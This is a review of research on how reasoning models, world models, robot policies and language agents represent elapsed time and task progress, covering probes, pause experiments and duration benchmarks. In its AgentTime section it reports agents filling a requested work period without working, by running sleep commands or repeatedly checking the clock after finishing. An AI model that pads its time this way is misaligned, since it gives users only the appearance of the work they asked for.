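None of the labels so far measures how much of a problem a model has solved. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) offers a definition that comes closer. It scores each step of a trace by the change in the probability of reaching the right answer, and by

length progress = expected length before − expected length after − length of the step,

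where "expected length" is the number of tokens still to come. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success and expects to need 1,000 more tokens. After a step of 100 tokens, the chance is 70% and the expected remainder is 800. The step has gained 10 percentage points and saved 100 tokens. If the model had instead spent those 100 tokens on a digression that changed neither number, it would have gained nothing and wasted 100 tokens. The digression is a null event, like the robot's pause, but a label based on position counts it as progress.

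In *Overclocking*, Eisenstadt and colleagues noticed that the progress readings often drop when a model starts to check its answer by solving the problem in another way. A token count would have kept rising, and a measure of completed work should not have fallen, since the first solution still exists. The readings seem to follow the kind of text the model is writing, and a second attempt looks like the beginning of a trace.

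*ROM* (2026) has better evidence of a signal for completed work. It examines the point where a trace turns from productive to redundant reasoning. In 61 traces from Qwen3-8B, a linear probe compared the last 20 tokens before this point with the first 20 after it. Position alone could not separate the two groups, and a classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 63.4% of the time. The probe was still right 84.6% of the time after whatever those words could predict was removed. Its output rises sharply at the boundary instead of building up over the trace, so it probably detects that a solution is finished and gives little information about how much remains before then.

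| Signal | What it most likely reflects | What editing it established |
|---|---|---|
| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Position in the line, with the remaining space worked out from the visible width | The model uses the count to decide where to break lines |
| Tenth of the trace (Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues) | Position and expected length, plus some content in the Qwen models | Not tested |
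| Progress direction (Eisenstadt and colleagues) | Wording typical of early or late parts of a trace | The direction changes when reasoning stops, but perhaps only by favouring certain words |
| Unmasked fraction in LLaDA and Dream | The share of the response already filled in, which the input shows | Late activations affect confidence, but the role of the fraction itself is unclear |
| Boundary signal in Qwen3-8B (*ROM*) | Completed work | No edit to the signal |

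The unmasked fraction measures work only as the share of positions filled, whether or not the words are right. For reasoning models, an experimenter could separate position, completed work and remaining length by inserting a few hundred tokens of redundant checking into the middle of a trace and letting the model continue. A position signal would rise by the number of tokens inserted, while a signal for completed work would not change. An estimate of the remaining length should change only if the model's continuations became longer or shorter.

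## What learned world models show

There is little direct evidence about whether learned world models represent elapsed time. They may seem more likely to do so than policies, because they learn to predict how their environment will change. The only attempt to decode elapsed time from a world model seems to be a student project, which found no such representation, probably for reasons that have little to do with the model. Stronger studies have looked for other variables, such as positions, scores, hidden objects and subgoals.

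### A null result in Crafter

In *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa probed DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model from experience and practises on the model's predictions. They trained it on Crafter, a survival game with a large map, and collected its activations for 9,712 images. They then trained linear probes and small neural networks to predict the player's position and a time label from those activations. For time, R² ranged from −0.026 to 0.006.

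It isn't clear what the time label was. The paper calls it "elapsed time" in one place and "episode count" in another, and the size of the errors suggests the second. If labels are spread evenly over a range of width L, always guessing the average gives a mean absolute error of L/4 and a root-mean-square error of L/√12. The reported errors of 65.9 and 75.6 both imply a range of about 260. Elapsed steps in a survival game should not be spread evenly, because every episode has early steps but only long episodes have late ones. A running episode count could be spread evenly, but a network has no obvious way to read it from the game.

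The model may also have had no past to remember. As *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out, DreamerV3's state has two parts:

- a recurrent state, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which depends on the previous state and action
- a stochastic state, zₜ, which the model samples using hₜ and the current image

Only h can carry information from earlier steps. Nonaka and colleagues write that they passed randomly sampled images through the model. If they fed in each image on its own, h started from the same blank value each time.

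The position scores fit this explanation, with an R² of 0.22 to 0.24 for z and about zero for h. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3 and two other world models on three simple control tasks. Position errors were mostly 0 to 7% of the errors obtained with shuffled labels. Crafter is harder because the screen shows only the area around the player, but finding no trace of position in the recurrent state suggests a problem with the set-up, which could easily have made the method miss a clock too.

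When DreamerV3's recurrent state does receive a history, it keeps some of it. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, trained a small version on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. A linear probe on h learned to tell whether the model's current surprise, the gap between what it expected and what it observed, was above the median. The probe's output closely followed a fading count of recent surprises,

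Cₜ = Σᵢ 0.95ⁱ · sₜ₋ᵢ,

where s is 1 at a step with above-median surprise and 0 otherwise. This count explained 80% of the variation in the output, and the current surprise alone explained 52%. On two other tasks the count explained 86% and 26%.

The signal C rises with each surprise and then halves about every 13 steps, so after a single surprise it shows how long ago the surprise happened. It cannot time an episode, because further surprises raise it again and constant surprise holds it at a ceiling of 20. Aadithiyan concludes that the model uses C, but the main evidence is that removing C changes the probe's output, which is almost guaranteed to happen whether or not the model uses it. Removing C did not clearly change the model's next-step predictions in any of five training runs.

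### Ball, paddle and score

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts later tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by diffusion. Zhang used 10,000 frames per game and compared the models with probes on the raw pixels. These are the R² values of the best linear probes for Breakout:

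| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The ball's position is much easier to read from either model than from the pixels. Zhang did not test time. The score comes closest to a measure of progress, since in Breakout it rises as the player breaks bricks and never falls. But the game displays the score on the screen, and raw pixels predict it as well as the models do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a representation should count as a world model only if it is not a trivial consequence of the data or the task, a condition the score does not meet.

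A probe for elapsed time in Breakout would probably have performed well for the same reason, because the score and missing bricks show roughly how long a game has lasted. Zhang also acknowledges that probes on single frames may miss what the transformer encodes about time.

To test whether IRIS uses these variables, Zhang pushed its hidden states along the probe directions. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, but large pushes in most directions would probably have a similar effect. Showing that the model can be steered would require the predicted ball to move to the position the edit specified.

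### Processes out of view

If a world model keeps track of time, a burning match that it hides from view should be shorter when it reappears. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) tested this in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* by having video generators start a process like this, hide it and then show it again. When the process stayed in view, it advanced in 84.6% of clips from Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, two generators released in 2025. When something blocked the view or the lights went out, it advanced in 17.4% of Veo 3's clips and 13.1% of Sora 2 Pro's. In models that let the user turn the camera away, it advanced in fewer than 5% of clips.

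This comes closest to a behavioural test of time that passes unseen, but it checks only whether the process advanced, not whether it advanced by the right amount. A generator could also fail because it did not retain information about the process, even if it tracked the elapsed time.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, help separate these explanations. They hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts hidden parts of a video, and compared its predictions with scenes in which the ball was present or absent. When the rest of the frame was visible, the predictions switched within 0.3 seconds to matching the scenes without the ball. The model failed to keep representing the object, so the result provides little evidence about how it represents time.

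After extra training on videos in which part of the frame disappears until the end of the clip, the model kept the ball in its predictions for longer. But 0.8 seconds after the ball vanished, 77% of the predictions were closest to a scene in which the ball had stopped where it was last visible, and only 18% were closest to one in which it had kept moving.

### Slow features and clocks

V-JEPA 2 is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). A JEPA predicts its own representation of a missing or future frame, whereas other world models predict the frame's pixels. The task therefore becomes easier if the network represents only what is easy to predict.

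*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) shows that a network trained to predict its own future representations can encode a video's fixed background pattern and ignore everything else. The representation is then the same at every step, so predicting no change gives zero error. Training also penalises a network that represents all inputs alike, but this one avoids the penalty because the pattern differs between videos.

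The experiments used 17-frame videos of a single moving dot. JEPAs represented the dot's position well when the background noise changed with every frame, but failed when the noise was fixed. A model that reconstructed pixels worked with moderate levels of either kind of noise.

The same failure occurs in real robot videos, where the room and lighting differ between episodes. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, measured what share of the variation in a JEPA's representations occurred within episodes. In collapsed models it was about 1%, so almost none of the variation could track elapsed time or anything else that changes during an episode. The share rose to 12% when the model also had to infer the robot's action from two successive representations.

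A feature that is constant within an episode cannot be a clock, since it has the same value at step 10 as at step 200. It can still give a time probe a misleadingly good score. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of frames from 100-step episodes in a kitchen and 300-step episodes in a workshop. A probe that could detect only the room would predict step 50 for the kitchen and step 150 for the workshop. It would reach an R² of 0.38 without being able to order two frames from the same episode.

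If a fan turns by 6° per frame, however, the model can predict its next angle perfectly by adding 6° to the current one. Zhang, Terver and colleagues note that their analysis does not distinguish such an object from the background, because neither adds any prediction error. If the fan always starts at the same angle, its angle gives the elapsed time for the first 60 frames and then repeats. The training objective allows a model to represent the fan, but does not encourage this any more than representing the wallpaper.

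The fan would be a clock in the scene, but many JEPAs cannot track time internally. The encoder in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which H-JEPA uses at its lowest level, computes each representation from a single frame, so, like a memoryless policy, it cannot store elapsed time. A recurrent encoder could increment an internal counter at every step, and that counter would be as predictable as the fan.

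Maes and colleagues report that the representations of successive frames follow straighter paths as training proceeds, though nobody trained the model to do this. If a representation moved along a straight path at a steady speed, its distance from the start would measure elapsed time, but that measure would stop increasing whenever the scene stopped changing. They probed the representations for locations and angles but not for time.

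### Subgoals without labels

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found a variable that follows the course of a task. They trained a transformer on recordings of agents visiting numbered cells in a small grid world. A typical task is 0-1-4-5-0-1, in which each pair of cells is one subgoal. The transformer learned to predict the agent's next action and, with a small weight in the loss, the next observation, so it is both a policy and a world model. The recordings had no labels for the task or the current subgoal.

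A linear probe identified the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards. Guessing among the four subgoals would give 25%. The probe became more confident as an agent moved, presumably because the agent's path reveals where it is going.

Kobayashi and colleagues could also steer the model. They trained a small linear module for each subgoal, using subgoal labels, and inserted it near the middle of the network. Switching the modules on in the right order made the model complete longer tasks, in orders it had not seen in training. They then trained a controller without subgoal labels, which learned to switch when the subgoal changed. In a version with a simulated four-legged robot, forcing the controller's setting for "go to blue" at step 30 raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%.

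A subgoal is what the agent is trying to do now, and knowing it isn't enough to work out how far the agent has got. In the task 0-1-4-5-0-1, the agent pursues the subgoal 0-1 at the beginning and again at the end. Progress is 0.17 halfway through the first attempt and 0.83 halfway through the second, so these moments could not be distinguished even with a perfect reading of the subgoal.

To track progress, the model would also need to count completed subgoals, but its training did little to encourage this. In the 16 training tasks, each subgoal has two possible successors, which are the same whether it comes first or second. For example, 0-1 can be followed by 4-5 or 6-7. The tasks cover every three-subgoal sequence that these rules allow. If the tasks were equally common in the recordings, a count would not have helped the model predict the next subgoal.

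### An experiment that would settle the question

To test a world model for a clock, an experimenter should vary the elapsed time while keeping the present observation the same. The cube task from earlier suits this, because the scene looks the same after each placement. A recurrent world model could watch four recordings that all end with the same image:

| Recording | Elapsed time | Steps since last placement | Placements |
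|---|---|---|---|
| A: two placements, then a 20-step wait | 420 | 20 | 2 |
| B: two placements, then a 120-step wait | 520 | 120 | 2 |
| C: a 100-step wait, two placements, then a 20-step wait | 520 | 20 | 2 |
| D: a 300-step wait, one placement, then a 20-step wait | 520 | 20 | 1 |

The model has to process each recording from its first frame, so that its recurrent state contains the whole history. A clock for the episode should then read the same for B, C and D, and lower for A. A timer that restarts at each placement would read differently only for B, and a count would differ only for D.

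The training data should include pauses of random length, or the model may react to the long waits simply because they are unfamiliar. The experimenter should also run the probe on an untrained copy of the network, since untrained recurrent agents can have time cells.

Editing the recurrent state could then show whether the model uses the signal. DreamerV3 predicts at every step whether the episode will continue. If training episodes always end after a fixed number of steps and the model uses the signal, replacing its recurrent state at the end of recording A with the one from recording C should make it predict the end 100 steps sooner.

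*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) reports a similar result in networks that repeat a sequence several times and then stop. Between two copies, the researchers changed the hidden state to resemble a state with one fewer copy remaining. The network stopped one copy early and made no mistakes in the tokens before that.

Both tasks reward a network for correctly predicting when an episode ends, so an internal clock would be part of the solution. An experimenter could test whether a clock also develops when it is not needed by training a second model on episodes that end with the same small probability at every step.

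## Changing the apparent passage of time in robot policies

Zhang and An tested robot policies by changing the elapsed time without changing the state of the task, as just proposed for world models. Their main policy comes from Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), who released it with *RoboMME*, a set of 16 simulated tasks that require memory. Several of these tasks involve counting, and Zhang and An concentrated on two. The *pick task* is the cube task from earlier, with one to five repetitions before the button press. In the *swing task*, the robot carries a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times before pressing the button.

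The policy's memory, described earlier, holds 32 evenly spaced frames with time stamps, so elapsed time is part of the input. It is unclear whether the policy uses elapsed time to decide when to stop.

### Pauses that change nothing

Zhang and An interrupted the robot twice in each episode, after steps 48 and 160, with behavior that did not complete a repetition. In one version the robot stood still for five seconds (100 steps), in another it rolled its wrist back and forth for the same length of time, and in a third it closed its gripper on the air above the cube and returned to where it had been.

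They also ran each interruption in a *hidden* condition. The robot paused exactly as before, but the frames from the pause did not enter the memory and the time stamps did not advance. If the interruption itself disrupted the robot's behavior, it would do so in this condition too.

| Interruption | Pick task, in memory | Pick task, hidden | Swing task, in memory | Swing task, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
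| None | 47 | – | 44 | – |
| Two pauses | 16 | 45 | 10 | 47 |
| Two wrist rolls | 16 | 46 | 10 | 45 |
| Two grasps at air | – | – | 23 | 47 |

The numbers are successes in 50 episodes, and every condition uses the same 50 episodes. Repeated runs of one condition differed by up to eight successes, so small differences could be noise, but the pauses changed the number of successes by far more than that.

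Nearly all the failures under pauses were early stops (34 of 34 on the pick task and 36 of 40 on the swing task), which Zhang and An call *phantom progress*. On the pick task, all 16 episodes that required only one repetition succeeded, and none that required two or more did. When only one repetition was required, the first chance to press the button was also the right one.

Results from a single pause at step 300 of the pick task suggest that the policy had not simply learned to finish whenever it was interrupted. Episodes with one or two repetitions were almost over by then, and 25 of 26 succeeded. Of the 24 episodes with more repetitions left, only one succeeded. The pause caused failures later, when the robot next had to choose between picking up the cube and pressing the button.

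### Speeding up and slowing down the clock

Because the demonstrations proceed at a steady pace, the policy can learn to use the time stamps as a shortcut for counting. Elapsed time alone predicts the count almost as well in the swing demonstrations (80%) as in the pick demonstrations (89%). The figures were 92% and 93% for two sets of real-robot demonstrations with exactly three repetitions. The figure fell to 62% across a broader set of real tasks, so the shortcut is less reliable when people work at an irregular pace.

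To see whether the policy takes this shortcut, Zhang and An multiplied all the time stamps by a constant, without adding pauses or changing the frames. When the clock ran 1.5 times too fast, successes on the pick task fell from 47 to 18, and all 32 failures were early presses. At half speed, successes fell to 24, and 23 of the 26 failures involved extra repetitions or running out of time. The slowed time stamps stayed within the range seen in training, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain that result. On the swing task, the slow clock hurt performance similarly, but the fast one reduced successes only from 44 to 37.

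The length of a pause also affects when the robot presses, as expected if the policy relies on a clock. Suppose the robot has to place the cube four times, which normally leads to a press at about step 729. Two 15-second pauses add 600 steps. After one placement, the robot has done about 279 steps of work, but about 879 have passed, so a policy that relies on a clock should press immediately. A policy that counted the two pauses together as one repetition would press after three placements. Zhang and An ran this test on a stamped policy they had trained. In 34 of 36 early presses on tasks with three or more repetitions, the robot had completed at most one. They had not chosen this measure in advance, so they committed to it and repeated the test on new episodes, where all 29 early presses came after exactly one repetition.

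A policy can even rely on a clock instead of the observation that a task is meant to test. In an exploratory experiment on another benchmark, MIKASA-Robo, a light blinks up to five times and the robot must press a button as many times. The policy succeeded in 24 of 50 episodes, and in 23 when Zhang and An hid the light completely. More blinks take longer, so the length of the blinking period indicates how many there were. When they made that period last 50 steps regardless of the number of blinks, successes fell to 6, and five of those six episodes had five blinks, which normally take 39 to 47 steps.

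### The same failure without time stamps

Removing the time stamps does not protect the policy from pauses. The version that Zhang and An trained without them counted as well as the version with them and, as expected, was unaffected by a faster clock. But two five-second pauses reduced its successes from 42 to 21 out of 50 on the pick task and from 47 to 14 out of 50 on the swing task. Hiding the pauses brought the successes back up to 44 and 46.

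The pause still takes up room in the memory. After 450 steps of work and 200 steps of pausing, about 10 of the 32 evenly spaced frames show the robot standing still. Three controls narrow down why this matters:

- Replacing every pause frame with one earlier frame, of the robot just before it first stopped, left success low (17 and 13). What the pause frames show is therefore unimportant.
- Filling the same slots with copies of working frames, without a pause, did little harm (38 and 48). So the policy does not fail because it has fewer distinct frames of real work.
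- Inserting blocks of identical frames, also without a pause, did more harm as the blocks grew. Two such frames had no effect, but twelve reduced success to 24 and 23.

The policy without stamps evidently treats a run of unchanging frames as a sign of progress, though it is unclear from the controls which property of the run it responds to. It also seems to respond differently from the stamped policy. When the swing task required three swings, all 14 of its early presses came after two swings, as if it had counted the pauses together as one swing. The stamped policy pressed after one swing in 19 of 21 cases. A second pair of training runs showed the same contrast less clearly, and longer pauses gave mixed results, so it is unclear whether the policy without stamps measures how long a pause lasts.

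The controls show that a pause can mislead the policy through the frames alone. They do not establish that the policy computes elapsed time, although the earlier probe's success in decoding elapsed time from this memory without timestamps might suggest that it does.

Pause frames can also displace frames the policy needs. In another *RoboMME* task, the robot watches a video of a route around sticks and then has to repeat the route. The video shares the 32 slots with what happens afterwards. A 15-second pause cut the video's share from about 24 slots to 10, and success fell from 33 to 7. When Zhang and An reserved the video's usual slots, success returned to 32 despite the pause. This failure involves no false progress, and changing the speed of the clock did not affect it.

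### What different memories let in

If the sampling of frames is to blame, memories that select their contents in other ways should fail under different interruptions. Zhang and An tested several policies from *RoboMME* on the pick task, with 15-second pauses and five-second wrist rolls:

| What the memory stores | No interruption | Pauses | Wrist rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced frames | 47 | 16 | 16 |
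| Parts of the image that changed | 39 | 30 | 21 |
| Frames chosen at subgoals | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Subgoals as text | 46 | 48 | 47 |

A memory that stores the changed parts of the image adds little while the robot stands still, but it keeps adding when the wrist rolls, because rolling constantly changes the image. Memories organised by subgoals, such as "pick up the cube for the second time", record neither interruption. But the version that stores frames sometimes recorded a failed grasp as a subgoal, and its success fell to 27 when the robot grasped at air. The text version solved only 1 of 50 episodes of the swing task even without interruptions.

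Policies without a useful memory were also unaffected by pauses, but only because they kept no count of repetitions that a pause could disturb. Even without interruptions, π0.5 solved nearly every episode with one repetition but almost none with more.

Two policies built by other groups, both of which add to their memory at every step, fit the pattern less well. LTM-π fell from 50 successes to 7 on the pick task under five-second pauses. Zhang and An had expected it to withstand them because it stores the change between successive frames, and there is almost no change when the robot is still. SimpleMemVLA still succeeded in 47 episodes. Memory growth alone therefore doesn't predict how badly a pause will affect a policy.

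### Training with pauses, or storing events

Zhang and An tried two remedies. First, they added one to three pauses, each lasting 1 to 30 seconds, to the memory in 80% of training samples, so that time would predict progress less well. Second, they left the trained policy unchanged and altered what entered its memory. A program searched for stretches in which the robot returned to an earlier pose, the scene around it was unchanged, and it had neither made nor broken contact with anything. The program reduced each stretch to a single frame, shortened long periods of stillness, and renumbered the remaining frames so that the clock advanced only with events.

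| Policy | Pick, no pause | Pick, pauses | Swing, no pause | Swing, pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped policy | 41 | 17 | 48 | 10 |
| With event-indexed memory | 36 | 34 | 48 | 30 |
| Stamped policy, retrained on a second machine | 32 | 16 | 46 | 11 |
| With pause training | 24 | 25 | 19 | 10 |
| With milder pause training | 39 | 19 | 48 | 12 |

The two pause-trained policies come from the second machine, so the fair comparison is with the retrained policy. Pauses no longer lowered the first policy's performance on the pick task, but mainly because it could no longer count. It still solved every pick episode with one repetition but failed most episodes with more. Zhang and An suggest, in hindsight, that its counting had depended on the clock and that training removed this support. Milder pause training preserved more of the counting but gave little protection against pauses.

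Varying the pace of the demonstrations is another way to weaken the link between time and progress. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RESTA*, where the policy also receives the spacing between samples, but they did not test whether it helps a policy count. When Zhang and An combined changes of pace with pauses and replayed movements, their policy lost most of its counting ability too.

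Indexing by events worked better, and it also helped against wrist rolls and grasps at air. Its main weakness is its definition of an event. After releasing the cube, the robot lifts its gripper and lowers it to the same spot for the next repetition. The program can misclassify this motion as a stretch in which nothing happened and erase it, causing an extra repetition. On new episodes without interruptions, the released policy's successes on the pick task fell from 139 to 120 out of 150.

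The program also helped little with many short stops at random moments, which Zhang and An consider the most likely kind in a deployed robot. Such stops cut success on the pick task from 47 to 20, and event indexing raised it only to 27. The program relies on exact information from the simulator about contact forces and the robot's outline, so it is more useful as a test of the explanation than as a solution to the problem.

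Event-based memories have worked on real robots, although nobody tested them with the same pauses. In the policy of Mark and colleagues, a vision-language model checks the camera images once a second for events such as a scoop landing in a bowl, and the policy receives only the frames the model selects. Average success on four tasks was 53.6%, compared with 12.8% when the frames were evenly spaced. Part of the advantage came from limited data, since evenly spaced frames caught up on a mug-swapping task once there were enough demonstrations. Event detection can also register progress that hasn't happened. The model sometimes classified an empty-handed drop as a successful one, and the robot then pressed the button too early.

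*KEMO* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler detector that does not query a vision-language model while the robot works. It looks for moments when the arm slows down and keeps a frame only if a separate image network detects a change from the last kept frame, which should exclude most pauses. Zeng, Ye and colleagues point out that retries lengthen an episode and so shift which frames an evenly spaced memory contains. On a task of covering and uncovering three blocks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 12 trials with event frames and in none with evenly spaced frames. That difference is too small to be conclusive, but the full system, which also gave extra weight to training samples near events, succeeded 9 times.

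### When the task needs a clock

Relying on a clock is a shortcut when waiting doesn't change the right action, but in other tasks the right action depends on how long the robot has waited. Zhang and An included one in which the robot must move an object while a timer is within a certain window. Their policy succeeded in all 50 episodes. With a fast clock it always moved too early, and with a slow clock it always moved too late. Hiding a pause from the policy had the opposite effect from before. With a short pause, the policy succeeded 35 times when it could see the pause and never when the pause was hidden, because hiding it removed time that had really passed.

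A memory that stores only events can do badly on tasks that depend on timing. In StopCube, the robot must press a button just as a moving cube reaches its target. Dai and colleagues report 42% success with a memory of evenly spaced frames, 0% with a memory of subgoal frames, and less than 1% with text subgoals from a trained model.

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, start from the example of making tea. Once the infuser is in the cup, the scene hardly changes, and the robot has to know how long ago it put the infuser there. A recurrent memory that updates once per observation can learn to count updates, but the count is wrong as soon as the camera or the policy runs at a different speed. Their design therefore measures the interval Δ between observations and updates each number in the memory by

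h_new = k · h_old + (1 − k) · ĥ, where k = exp(−Δ/τ).

The network computes the target ĥ and the time constant τ from the current observation and its memory. The measured interval determines how far the memory moves towards the target. Suppose a number in the memory starts at 0, with its target fixed at 1 and τ fixed at four seconds. The number reaches 0.53 after three seconds, whether the robot has made 30 observations or 15.

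To test this, Liang and colleagues trained policies on ten observations per second and then ran them on five. In one task, the robot must hold a button down for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds:

| Memory | Success at 10 per second | Success at 5 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recurrent memory | 42.7% | 4.7% |
| The same, with the interval as an extra input | 44.0% | 5.3% |
| Their memory, told that every interval is 0.1 seconds | 88.0% | 0.7% |
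| Their memory, with measured intervals | 88.0% | 94.7% |

Adding the interval as an input barely helped the standard memory, probably because the interval was always 0.1 seconds in training, so the network could not learn what other values meant. The exponential formula specifies their effect in advance. A different kind of memory, with its step size scaled by the interval, also held up fairly well, at 46.0%. *Chronos Policy* (2026) similarly gives the policy the physical times at which the robot captured its observations and should carry out its actions.

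Liang and colleagues also changed the reported intervals without changing the robot's real schedule. Halving the intervals made the robot act late, and doubling them made it act early. With either change, the robot never succeeded at the button task or at a task in which it must pass through an opening six to nine seconds after a signal. In the second task, a linear probe on the memory estimated the time since the signal with an average error of 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds for a probe given only the time since the start of the episode. The policy received the intervals as input but no label for the time since the signal, so it learned to accumulate that time because its actions depended on it.

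When a real robot had to steep tea for three seconds, the new memory raised its success rate from 15% to 65% with one type of policy and from 25% to 75% with π0.5. The comparison policies had no memory, so these trials do not show how much of the gain came from measuring physical time.

Some tasks require tracking both repetitions and elapsed time, such as stirring a cup three times and then letting the tea steep. Zhang and An recommend giving the policy the time as a separate input and letting only events determine what the memory stores. Liang and colleagues' memory combines events and time, since it keeps changing while the robot waits. It achieved 75% and 90% success on a real counting task, but they did not interrupt the robot between repetitions, so their memory could still be vulnerable to phantom progress.

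## How language agents handle durations and deadlines

Liang and colleagues' robot memory receives the measured interval between observations. A language agent usually receives only text, so it has to infer how long it has been running from what it reads and writes. If a user asks the agent to spend an hour improving a program, it may need to forecast how long the work will take, judge how much of the hour has passed, and keep working until the hour is over. It may also need to change its plans as the end approaches, for instance by testing what it has instead of starting a new feature.

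An agent can be good at one time-related task and bad at another. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents, and the one with the most accurate forecasts was the worst at working for a requested time. Tests like these measure only behaviour, so they give only indirect evidence about internal variables, whereas the probes of reasoning traces read activations.

### Why tokens and turns do not give the time

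Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, write the relation between text and time as

wall-clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

A model could keep track of the first factor, but the second depends on the computer it runs on. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Some providers also offer the same model at different speeds.

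A model's speed varies even on one machine, depending on how many requests it handles at once. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) ran the small model Qwen3-8B on a single graphics processor. With 8 simultaneous requests, a 45-second deadline left time for about 1,500 tokens per answer. With 56, it left time for about 600, and the share of reasoned answers that met the deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

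Token counts also miss the time a model spends waiting. A user may take several minutes to type one line, or paste a long document in a second. A one-line command can start a test that runs for an hour. Counting turns is no better as a measure of time, since one turn may be a quick file listing and the next a long computation.

A language model's activations depend on the tokens in its context. If two runs produce identical transcripts but one takes ten minutes and the other an hour, the activations are the same in both. The same is true of a memoryless robot policy in an unchanging scene. The model may represent the number of tokens or steps so far, but it can only get wall-clock time from its input, such as a time stamp in a log, the output of a clock command, or the outside signals that some agents appear to have used to find out when their runs would end.

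### Working for a requested time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) used 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to software projects and AI research. It removed the benchmarks' time limits and told the agent to work for a full N minutes or hours. Each agent attempted every task three times from scratch, and each requested duration was typically four times as long as the one before. The requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours.

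Each model ran in its developer's *harness*, the software that gives the model its task, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code. All three could check the time, but they could not see the separate timer that measured the length of each run.

| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Early | Late | Typical factor off | Increase in run time for a 16-fold longer request |
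|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

The last column compares runs of the same task. If run time grows as the request to the power β, a request 16 times longer makes the run 16^β times longer. Fable's β is 0.24, so its run would be 1.9 times longer. Pooling all tasks would give Fable a β of 0.59, which implies a run about five times longer, but only because longer requests went with harder tasks, which take longer anyway.

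Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest duration requested for a task. When asked to take 75 seconds, the agent must finish within four seconds of that target to be on time, so one slow step is enough to cause a miss.

To test whether the harness explained the difference between Astra and Fable, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the models' harnesses on 34 tasks. Fable's β rose from 0.07 in Claude Code to 0.23 in Codex, and Astra's fell from 0.92 in Codex to 0.78 in Claude Code. At these values, if the requested duration were 16 times longer, Fable would run at most 1.9 times longer in either harness, and Astra at least 8.7 times longer. Most of the gap therefore comes from the model. Astra's share of on-time runs dropped from 61% to 27% after the swap, but the swapped runs also used a different online provider, which may account for part of the drop.

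Fable seems to stop when it considers the task finished. It usually ran over the shortest time requested for each task and stopped early on the longest, at a median of 0.3 times the request. Its β was 0.77 on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve, and 0.16 on the rest. In one optimisation problem, it ran for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150. An agent that could not tell how much time had passed would have no obvious reason to follow requested durations so much more closely on open-ended tasks.

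Stopping early often did not lower the score. Astra ran about 12 times longer when asked for the longest duration than when asked for the shortest, but its score was the same for 64% of tasks and rose for only 23%. But on one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

Astra sometimes filled the time without working. Of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, it re-checked earlier work in 74, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. Sleeping was more common, at 29%, in the 49 on-time runs on tasks other than exam questions. On an exam question, Fable similarly had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request and then kept calling the clock until the time was up.

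These runs show that an agent can end on time by checking a clock, without any internal estimate of elapsed time. In one of the swapped runs, however, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question and thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock. It said it was checking to keep to the 1.25 minutes requested. It answered 15 minutes into the run. Fable produced about 80 tokens per second on such questions, so it had probably written some 48,000 tokens before that first check. Writing that many in 75 seconds would have required 640 tokens per second. Even a rough token count should have shown that the time had long passed, but Fable either had no such count or did not use it.

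### Forecasting how long a task will take

Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how many seconds they would take on each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. GPT-5's median prediction was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Predictions from two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were closer on average but did not correlate significantly with the actual durations.

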